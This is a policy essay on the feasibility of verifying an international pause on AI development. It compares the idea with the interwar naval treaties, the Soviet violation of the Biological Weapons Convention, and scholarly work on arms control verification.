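The right-hand column is probably closer to Plan A, because the plan would require AI companies to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would keep an advantage in compute but give up its lead in algorithms. Equals could then sustain a five-year pause only if compute grew very slowly or monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half the assumed price, they could sustain it with compute doubling every 18 months.

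Even these dates may be too generous, because they ignore the chips the countries would accumulate before the pause. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates that an explosion that would otherwise take a year could be over in two weeks in 2033 and in less than a day in 2040. To have even a 32% chance of catching a violation within two weeks, inspectors would need to uncover violations in about five weeks on average, instead of 31 months. At Gan's price, that would cost about fifteen times what either country would pay.

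Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, acknowledged to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if an agreement collapsed, the countries might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants both countries to be able to destroy the data centres built after the agreement, which would return them roughly to where they started. Plan A relies on what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction: American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within the rival's reach, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side.

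Forethought doubts that the countries could detect a violation and destroy the cheater's compute within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. In Gan's game, the compliant country punishes a cheater by resuming its own development. Under Plan A, the compliant country would have to destroy the rival's data centres knowing that it would lose its own, a problem that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also raises. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might be most of the economy. A president might prefer to race instead.

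China would have another reason to hesitate before signing, because the destruction would reduce its compute relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. After the destruction, both countries would rely on chips they had kept in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. The threat would therefore deter Chinese cheating better than American cheating, which should reassure the United States.

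In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the stock of compute would keep that time at about 12 months throughout the pause. Forethought leans towards a version of this freeze, in which the countries would stop building chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. The drawbacks are that better software is easier for a secret project to steal and may produce AI whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. Forethought would still start there, because governments could build more data centres later if they changed their minds, but would find it very hard to tear down any they had already built.

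## The interwar naval treaties as a precedent

Gan's example of cheating is hypothetical, but critics of restraint can also cite historical cases. In May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the R Street Institute argued that great-power agreements to limit technology fail in two ways. A country may openly leave and build whatever it wants while its former partners remain constrained, as the institute says Japan did when it left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Or it may stay in and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The institute blames both failures on how hard it is to verify compliance and how little countries lose by defecting.

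The naval treaties are a test of both claims, because several navies cheated before Japan left.

### What the treaties limited and how they ended

The First World War did not stop the United States, Britain and Japan from building battleships. The historian Roger Dingman wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010 that Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history and Japan's parliament voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Before the Washington conference of November 1921, President Harding told Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes to talk sweetly at first and, if the other powers refused to agree, to say "God damn you, it's a race!" Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the powers stop building battleships and battlecruisers, scrap many of those they had and keep to a fixed ratio.

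Five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It set a 5:5:3 ratio for American, British and Japanese capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), with smaller shares for France and Italy. According to a 1991 U.S. Naval Institute article, the treaty also began a ten-year building holiday and capped individual ships at 35,000 tons for battleships, 27,000 for aircraft carriers and 10,000 for cruisers. Japanese strategists doubted that 60% of American strength would be enough to win a battle in the Pacific. Japan accepted the ratio after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen many of their island bases there, which would leave an advancing American fleet with fewer places to resupply.

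The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The three main naval powers added those limits in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In the table below, the capital ship totals come from the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the carrier totals from Somogyi and Blanton's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022), and the rest from the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

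| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
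| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Many Japanese admirals hated the London treaty. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved, and a gunman shot Hamaguchi six weeks later. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy, while Japan invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was withdrawing from all naval limits, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts. It demanded parity with the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it walked out of the last conference in January 1936. The limits lapsed at the end of that year.

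The R Street Institute dates Japan's unrestricted building to 1934, two years too early. The institute also wrongly attributes Japan's exit to verification problems. Japan announced its withdrawal two years in advance, so no inspections were needed to detect it.

### Declared and actual tonnages

The treaties had no inspectors. The London treaty required each country to tell the others a new ship's displacement, dimensions and largest gun calibre within a month of laying it down and again within a month of completing it, but some governments cheated by sending false figures.

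| Ships | Treaty that applied | Tons declared or allowed | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myōkō class, Japan | Washington, 1922 | 10,000 | About 11,600 |
| Mogami class, Japan | London, 1930 | 8,500 | About 11,000 |
| Deutschland, Germany | Versailles, 1919 | 10,000 | About 10,600 |
| Admiral Graf Spee, Germany | Versailles, 1919 | 10,000 | Probably 14,000 |

Japan put fifteen guns on each of its Mogami-class cruisers, which it declared at 8,500 tons. The real design weight was 9,500 tons, and the finished ships were heavier still. In 1935, British naval intelligence showed the declared figure to the navy's head of ship construction, who concluded that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence, lists the "official" 8,500 tons beside an American estimate of 14,000. By then Japan had rebuilt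 the ships with heavier guns, which treaties no longer prohibited.

The German ships are weaker evidence about negotiated limits, because the victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany and did not invite it to the Washington conference. The size of the German violation also depends on how one measures a ship's weight. Versailles set its limit by an older method, and the naval powers later adopted "standard displacement", which leaves out fuel. A member of parliament asked the British government to convert 10,000 tons from one measure to the other, but it could not, because Germany had not published how much fuel the ships would carry (Hansard, 1929). The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Admiral Scheer* (1942) still listed one of Graf Spee's sister ships at 10,000 tons standard and 13,483 "normal". So the 14,000 tons in NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee* may not be directly comparable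 with the limit. A 1931 newspaper article in Papers Past praised German ingenuity for building such formidable ships within the rules.

Italy cheated too, and Britain found out by accident. In August 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia off Spain, and it went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs. According to the naval blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, British dockyard workers could easily tell that the ship was far heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared. They reported this to their superiors, but Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden never raised it with Rome. He may have seen little point in enforcing limits that were due to lapse in four months. In Gan's game, a compliant country responds as soon as it catches a cheater, but Britain, which was complying, had evidence that Italy was cheating and did not respond.

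### Rivalry moves to other ships

Navies got around the Washington treaty mainly by legal means, putting their money into whatever it limited less. They built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton maximum, and in the five years after the treaty Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. A 1927 conference in Geneva ended without agreement on cruisers. Before it began, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". Governments extended the limits only three years later, after a stock market crash had made them all want to save money.

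The 1922 treaty limited carriers too, but the navies had used hardly any of their carrier allowances, whereas their battleship allowances were nearly full. The treaty also let each country convert two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States converted Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and Kaga. Somogyi and Blanton think these provisions did much to encourage carrier building and the carrier's later dominance. The treaty also left a loophole by not counting carriers of 10,000 tons or less. Japan laid down a small carrier, Ryūjō, in 1929, and the London treaty closed the loophole the following year by counting carriers of any size.

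The governments limited the battleship, which most admirals considered decisive, and so sped up the development of the aircraft carrier, which would replace it.

### Whether the limits weakened the United States

The limits on battleships reduced the American fleet. According to the historian William Braisted, in Kansas State University's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, they came to about half of what the navy's advisory board had proposed. But it is unclear whether Congress would have paid for a larger fleet, since Senator William Borah was trying to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's budget before the conference met.

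The United States chose to build fewer cruisers than the treaties allowed. In the mid-1920s, under President Calvin Coolidge, Congress authorised eight of the large cruisers that the admirals wanted but at first funded only two. The London treaty then spread out the rest of the American programme. It limited Japan to 60% of the American allowance in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed not to finish its last one until 1938, so Japan would have 72% of the American total in 1935. After Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, he got Congress to approve more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years, largely to bring the fleet up to the strength the treaties had allowed all along.

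The critics' argument that the treaties made it easier not to build is stronger than their argument about legal limits. Dingman thinks Coolidge's reluctance to fund cruisers may have reflected his hope that another conference would limit them. The United States was also slow to react once Japan gave notice of withdrawal. Japan laid down two large new carriers in 1937 and 1938, but Congress did not authorise Hornet, an additional American carrier, until 1938. The treaties did not require this delay. The remaining powers signed a new London treaty in 1936 with ways out if others broke the limits. For example, the text held by the National Library of New Zealand makes the 14-inch limit on battleship guns conditional on the other Washington signatories accepting it. Naval Gazing (2019) adds that a country could in theory declare the whole treaty void if its security required that. The R Street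 Institute is therefore wrong that Japan's former partners had to stay within limits that Japan had abandoned, though it is right that they were slow to exceed them.

The freeze on Pacific bases did the clearest harm. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, with a terrible loss of life when American forces had to retake them. Congress probably would not have paid to fortify the islands in the 1920s, but the treaty prohibited it.

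### Whether the limits held Japan back

Japan negotiated from a weak position. *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's economy at 18% of the American one in 1921, and its capital ships at 55% of the American total. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit on both countries would also shrink the fleet that threatened Japan. By that reasoning, the treaty's 60% ratio was generous to Japan.

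But the United States was not planning to use all of its wealth. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* projects that without a treaty, the 1926 battle fleets would have had 51 British ships, 35 American and 26 Japanese, giving Japan 74% of the American number. It also argues that Japan would have run out of money first. The treaty therefore left Japan weaker relative to the United States than its building plans would have, but much stronger than it could have remained in an all-out race. Whether that was a good bargain for the United States depends on how likely such a race was, and American voters in 1921 did not want to pay for one.

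Hamaguchi warned in 1930 that rejecting the London treaty could start a race Japan could not win. The admirals later prevailed and that race began after 1936, so defection ultimately hurt Japan. Some Japanese historians later concluded that the country had prospered under the limits and might have avoided the war if its politicians had stood up to the military.

### How much the cheating mattered

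The excess tonnage was small. Four Mogami-class ships were each about 2,500 tons over their declared weight and four Myōkō-class ships were each about 1,600 tons over the limit, a total excess of about 16,400 tons. That is between 4% and 5% of Japan's London treaty allowance for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and a tenth of the gap between the Japanese and American allowances. Other ships were also overweight, so the true total was higher. But Japan finished only two of the Mogami class before the limits lapsed, and some of the added weight came from repairs after trials showed that the ships were unstable and their hull welds were cracking.

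Japan gained more from a design feature that weighing the ships would not have revealed. While still a member of the London treaty, it prepared to leave by designing the Mogami class so that the navy could replace the ships' 6.1-inch guns with the 8-inch guns of a heavy cruiser. Japan began making the change in 1939, when it was legal, and so added four heavy cruisers to the twelve the treaty had allowed it.

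Japan's open exit from the treaties did more damage than its secret cheating, which did not decide the Pacific war. The carriers Japan laid down openly after the limits ended were much more useful than anything it gained by cheating, and Somogyi and Blanton report that they made its planners more confident about attacking Pearl Harbor.

Historians now mostly agree that the treaties saved money and improved relations for a while, without ending competition among navies. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *Warships After Washington*, its author, John Jordan, does not consider the 1922 treaty disastrous for any of the five countries. Dingman reports recent judgments that tight limits and budgets made American admirals more inventive, particularly in planning how to cross the Pacific without fortified bases. Britain did worse, since the treaty prolonged its superiority and encouraged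 a reliance on big ships and its Singapore base that ended in defeat in 1942. According to Hone's *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy* (1979), the system's main purpose was to leave each navy strong enough to defend itself but too weak to risk a war. By that standard it failed, because Japan risked a war five years after the limits ended.

### What carries over to AI

An AI agreement that fixed an American lead could end as the naval treaties did, with the government in second place no longer willing to accept that position. Japan accepted an inferior ratio for about twelve years before insisting on parity, and its politics had changed more over that period than its security needs. The agreement could copy the treaties' escalator clauses, so that the United States was free of its own limits as soon as China left, but it could not make a future Congress act quickly.

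A cap on training compute would almost certainly shift investment towards better algorithms, better data and more compute for running finished models. If one of these turned out to be as important as the aircraft carrier was, the cap would have hastened a kind of progress that is harder to limit.

Understated figures would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than they were for the naval treaties. An engineer could tell by looking that a Mogami-class cruiser weighed more than 8,500 tons, and one visit to a dry dock exposed Gorizia's true weight. A training run that used 30% more compute than its owner declared would have no such outward sign. An equivalent of the gun swap would also be easier, because a company can switch chips from serving customers to training a new model far faster than a shipyard can replace a turret. However, most proposals for a verified pause include checks of data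 centres, while the naval powers relied on the figures they declared to one another.

The greatest difference between the naval treaties and an AI pause is how long it takes to gain from a violation. Mogami took almost four years to build, so a country that gave two years' notice and started a forbidden ship the same day would still have been building it when the limits ended, and foreign spies could have watched the yard. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks a pause on its first day catches up in twelve months. Two years' notice would therefore protect the United States only if China kept to the limits until the notice ran out.

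## The Soviet biological weapons programme as a precedent

Unlike Japan, which announced that it was leaving the naval treaties, the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention in secret. It signed the convention in April 1972, ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it, and was still denying this when the country collapsed in 1991. The R Street Institute uses the case as its example of a country that cheats without leaving a treaty. It is the strongest precedent that critics of restraint have, but it is also an extreme one. According to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Russia's confession in 1992 is the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms control treaty made since the Second World War.

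### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon renounced US biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before negotiations on the convention, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile, though it kept working on defences. Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a treaty, but the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971.

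Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators then cut a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. American officials doubted that Moscow would accept inspectors, and Cross (2021) reports that the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement". A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

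At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme dating from 1928. The R Street Institute is therefore wrong to say that the secret work began after the Soviet Union signed. This order is more worrying for an AI agreement, because a government that planned to cheat before signing could hide chips before inspectors had counted any.

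The Soviet motives were only partly military. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for the programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The generals believed that the United States was ahead in the arms race, and they had good reason to think they could keep the programme secret.

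Many Soviet officials also refused to believe that Nixon had ended the American programme. Journalists watched the United States dispose of its weapons. A Soviet delegation toured the former American facilities in August 1972, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but they may not have told the people making decisions.

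After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army also encouraged the suspicion by using a double agent to send Moscow false messages that the programme was still going. The National Security Council learned of this in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In a 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty, and that there was no mention of it in the Soviet documents he had obtained.

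Whichever view is right, unilateral US restraint, though sincere and unusually public, failed to reassure the Soviet Union. This supports Dodge's doubts about leading by example.

### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for the pharmaceutical industry. It did make medical and veterinary products, some for export, but it answered to the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which ran the weapons programme and supplied most of its money and staff. Institutes from the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries also took part. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities altogether.

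Estimates of the programme's workforce range from about 35,000 to 65,000. The higher figure includes support staff and comes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, according to the Strategic Studies Quarterly review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) gives the same total, including about 30,000 people in Biopreparat, 15,000 in the 15th Directorate and 10,000 under the agriculture ministry. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number at 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. Some of the difference may come from who is counted, since roughly half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes.

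Even by the lowest estimate, the programme kept a remarkable number of people quiet. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, describes several levels of secrecy. New recruits thought they were doing ordinary research on disease. Those with the next level of clearance heard that the work was purely defensive, and scientists learned that they were making weapons only at the third level. Many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad.

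### Ten years of suspicion

In April 1979 maintenance workers at a military facility in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax escaped into the air. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, reports that at least 68 people died. Early reports in the Russian émigré press had put the toll at about a thousand.

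The CIA heard rumours of the accident by October 1979 but thought there was too little evidence to blame an illegal weapons store. Analysts then went back to satellite images from that spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the base. Around 1980, a CIA memorandum called the evidence of a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling".

Moscow blamed the anthrax deaths on contaminated meat. This was believable, since anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its case, and he was sceptical. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Even a proven leak might have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed. The US government also damaged its credibility by accusing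 Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators could not substantiate.

In 1988 Meselson still considered the meat story "completely plausible". He changed his mind after the Soviet collapse, when Russia let his team into Sverdlovsk. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), placed most of the victims in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility.

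Western governments had their breakthrough in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In *The Trilateral Agreement*, the British weapons expert David Kelly (2002) writes that the two governments had gathered an impressive amount of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but senior policymakers did not take it up until they had Pasechnik's account. By then the convention had been in force for more than fourteen years.

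Soviet leaders responded by continuing the cover-up. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents in which the foreign ministry proposed telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before, and the foreign ministry backed down. When the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, Biopreparat helped write the reply. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek, took the text to Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true", according to CISSM (2013).

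Over the next fourteen months, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Leitenberg says that Soviet documents prove Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it.

### Inspections that came too late

British and American experts first visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Officials closed off some laboratories by claiming they were under quarantine and described weapons test chambers as agricultural equipment, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

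In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and he later said so publicly. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a further programme of visits. Western teams went to four sites in 1993 and 1994 and found signs at three of them of weapons work since the convention took effect. But Russia refused to open its military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Russia had still not opened the three main ones when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was only defensive.

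These visits are evidence that inspectors can learn something even when the same equipment has peaceful and military uses. The inspectors found incriminating evidence despite the obstruction, although Pasechnik's information had told them where to go first. Smithson points out that United Nations inspectors also exposed a hidden biological weapons programme in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq, however, had just lost a war, and neither Washington nor Beijing would give foreign inspectors comparable powers. In the Russian case, the main problem was that the Western governments could not make Moscow grant access to the places it still kept closed.

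American companies were also reluctant to host Russian teams on return visits. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally, and the episode alarmed the rest of the pharmaceutical industry. In 2001, while other countries were still trying to give the convention a verification system, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). American AI companies, which closely guard their models' weights and training methods, could well object to inspections out of the same concern for commercial secrets.

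### What the treaty cost the United States

The American programme had some value when Nixon ended it. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe both superpowers as having advanced capabilities by the late 1960s, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says that the American effort had just reached fruition after 25 years. But Nixon decided to end the programme more than two years before the treaty, partly because of a poor CIA assessment that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons. What the United States gave up directly through the treaty was the freedom to change course later, which a party could regain by giving three months' notice.

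The treaty probably did indirect harm too. It made the Soviet Union look compliant, and Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. They could have spent more on vaccines and protective equipment without breaking any rule. It is hard to judge how much of this neglect was due to the treaty, since the United States had stopped taking biological weapons seriously before it signed.

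In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but did not withdraw from it and rearm. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its government had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use. An AI pause would be a much bigger sacrifice, because American companies and the armed forces want the technology they would be giving up. If China cheated, the United States could lose far more than it did under the convention.

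### Whether the cheating paid

The Soviet programme was large, but it gave Moscow no advantage that it ever used. Leitenberg writes that in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older types of weapon, without the genetic engineering that had justified the programme's expansion. The Soviet Union had factories in reserve that could have started mass production within a year of an order. Leitenberg believes the weapons could have reached Europe and China, but not the continental United States apart from Alaska. Smithson, relying largely on Alibek, says that Soviet plans included long-range missiles, whereas Leitenberg found no evidence that Moscow had a biological warhead for them.

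Secrecy limited the programme's value in peacetime, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Its weapons might still have killed enormous numbers of people in a war. Avoiding those deaths depended on the Cold War ending peacefully, so the fact that they were avoided is poor evidence that the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention was harmless.

It is even weaker evidence about AI. A biological weapon goes unused until someone decides to fight, but a government could use a secretly trained model immediately to break into computer systems or speed up its own research. Some of these uses would be hard to trace, so a country that cheated on an AI agreement could benefit without starting a war or revealing what it had.

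### Laboratories, data centres and algorithms

Smithson writes that biological weapons facilities have few outward signs, so satellites are of limited help in finding them. Large data centres are much easier to find, but research on algorithms may be harder to detect than work on biological weapons.

| | From outside | To a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Biological laboratory | Looks like a medical or food-industry site | Much of the equipment has peaceful uses |
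| Large AI data centre | Stands out by its size, power supply and cooling | The same chips can train a new model or serve customers |
| Research on algorithms | Looks like any office | Consists mostly of code and ideas, which are easy to hide |

Biopreparat is a good model for how a government might hide forbidden AI work inside a legitimate business. A Chinese company could hide a secret training run in a declared data centre that serves millions of customers. Checking for such a run would require access to the machines or their records.

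The Soviet precedent applies less well to an AI programme built entirely in secret. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme mainly on domestic resources, but training a frontier model in secret would take many advanced chips and a large supply of electricity, and China still buys some of its best chips from an American company. A small hidden stock of chips, like the one the Plan A forecasters considered, is more plausible.

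The Soviet case also gives a rough idea of how well intelligence works without inspections. The first reports of Sverdlovsk reached the West 55 months after the convention took effect. If clues arrived at random at that rate, the chance of getting one in any 12 months would be about 20%. If only Pasechnik's defection counts, because only that moved governments to act, the chance falls to 7%. In Gan's example, deterring cheating on a pause requires at least a 32% chance of detection. One case cannot establish a rate, but on this evidence, spies and defectors alone would probably not deter cheating on an AI pause.

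An AI agreement with data-centre inspections should work better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no routine checks. The Soviet violation is therefore much stronger evidence of Moscow's willingness to cheat than of what inspectors would have caught. The precedent is more worrying for research on algorithms, because a country could hide it as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work, and counting chips would not reveal it.

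## How often rivals have agreed to limit arms and kept to it

The naval treaties and the Soviet germ weapons programme are famous partly because they are cases where arms control failed. A fairer test of the critics' pessimism would cover all arms limitation agreements between rivals, including those that people have forgotten because they were uneventful.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. That is roughly seven a decade worldwide, under a generous definition that includes demilitarised zones, terms that winners imposed on losers, and deals between countries with fairly good relations. Agreements as ambitious as an AI pause are much rarer. Coe and Dalton (2023) write that states have tried comprehensive limits on arming only between the world wars and at the start of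 the Cold War.

Vaynman also argues that rivals don't need to trust each other before they negotiate. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't negotiate, but if a change of leader or public unrest lowers that figure to 50%, a deal with strict inspections becomes worth a try. She cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the superpowers concluded while Mikhail Gorbachev was fairly new and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Ronald Reagan. If she is right, Chinese hostility is less of an obstacle than Gray's paradox implies. But Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so Washington has had little reason of this kind to revise its view of Beijing.

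### The danger of proving compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare partly because the inspections that prove a country's compliance can also make it easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a country could prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect.

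In their model, one country could arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, a secret attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Let S be what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race, G what the cheater would gain from the new weapon compared with being punished, and k the cost of the attempt. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the watching country can make compliance worthwhile if:

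[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 5%, S is 2 and k is 0.1. If the weapon is worth 20 to the cheater, monitoring must catch at least 42% of failed attempts. If it is worth 30, the minimum rises to 68%. If monitoring that catches more than 50% would reveal so much that the watching country would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, the countries could limit the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one.

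Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a country would see its rival's cheating as soon as it began and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. An AI pause would be somewhat riskier, because a country that had stopped development might need months to restart. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a successful cheater reveals its new weapon immediately to gain bargaining power, but a country with a secret AI model would not need to do so.

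Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits the theory well. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted those inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers worried that the French would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them if they saw the "bareness of the cupboard".

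Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. But Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, so American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. He had another reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that protected him. Similarly, if Beijing refused to open its data centres, an agreement would be harder to verify, but the refusal would not prove that China was cheating.

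Coe and Vaynman chose three settings whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, rather than sampling failed negotiations at random. That share of spending makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40% of failed negotiations.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have limited some technologies and not others. They score each technology on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. A technology with both problems falls into what they call the "dead zone".

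They examine 24 technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. Their results give the following counts of cases in which states reached any agreement:

| | Less integrated | Deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 of 2 (long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology) | 16 of 16 (including warships, aircraft and artillery) |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 3 of 6 (nuclear, chemical and early biological technology) | 1 of 5 (biological technology since 1953) |

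States reached an agreement in all 18 cases where military use was easy to distinguish from civilian use, though in three of them the winners of a war imposed it on the losers. They reached one in only four of the 11 cases where the two uses were hard to distinguish. The effect of integration is less clear. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biological technology the same scores, low for military integration and high for civilian, but put only the biological case in the dead zone. If they had put both there, the hard-to-distinguish cases would split into two agreements out of five and two out of six, and integration would make almost no difference.

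The cases also overlap, since one treaty can limit aircraft, tanks and artillery together. An agreement counts even if it was weak or a party broke it. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention counts as the only success in the dead zone, even though the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the challenges of controlling it "insurmountable". Any sign that a system was military would probably be hidden in its code, and governments would refuse access to the code because the same methods run other weapons and commercial products. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be acceptable for a cyberattack, but hardly for losing control of an AI system.

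Coe and Vaynman's forecast concerns limits on military AI, but many proposals would limit all large training runs, so inspectors would not need to tell military models from civilian ones. They mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. An AI pause would be less disruptive than that if people could keep using existing models, but inspectors would then have to tell training from ordinary use.

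Nuclear technology gives supporters a better precedent. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet most countries accept international inspections of such plants. Coe and Vaynman point out that these plants are large and few, while turning the material into a weapon is small-scale work that is easy to disguise. The plants resemble large data centres in that respect. But Vaynman and Volpe think states accept nuclear inspections because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. Inspecting a data centre could reveal a good deal about both.

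### Five treaties and their breaches

| Treaty | Verification | Main breach | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
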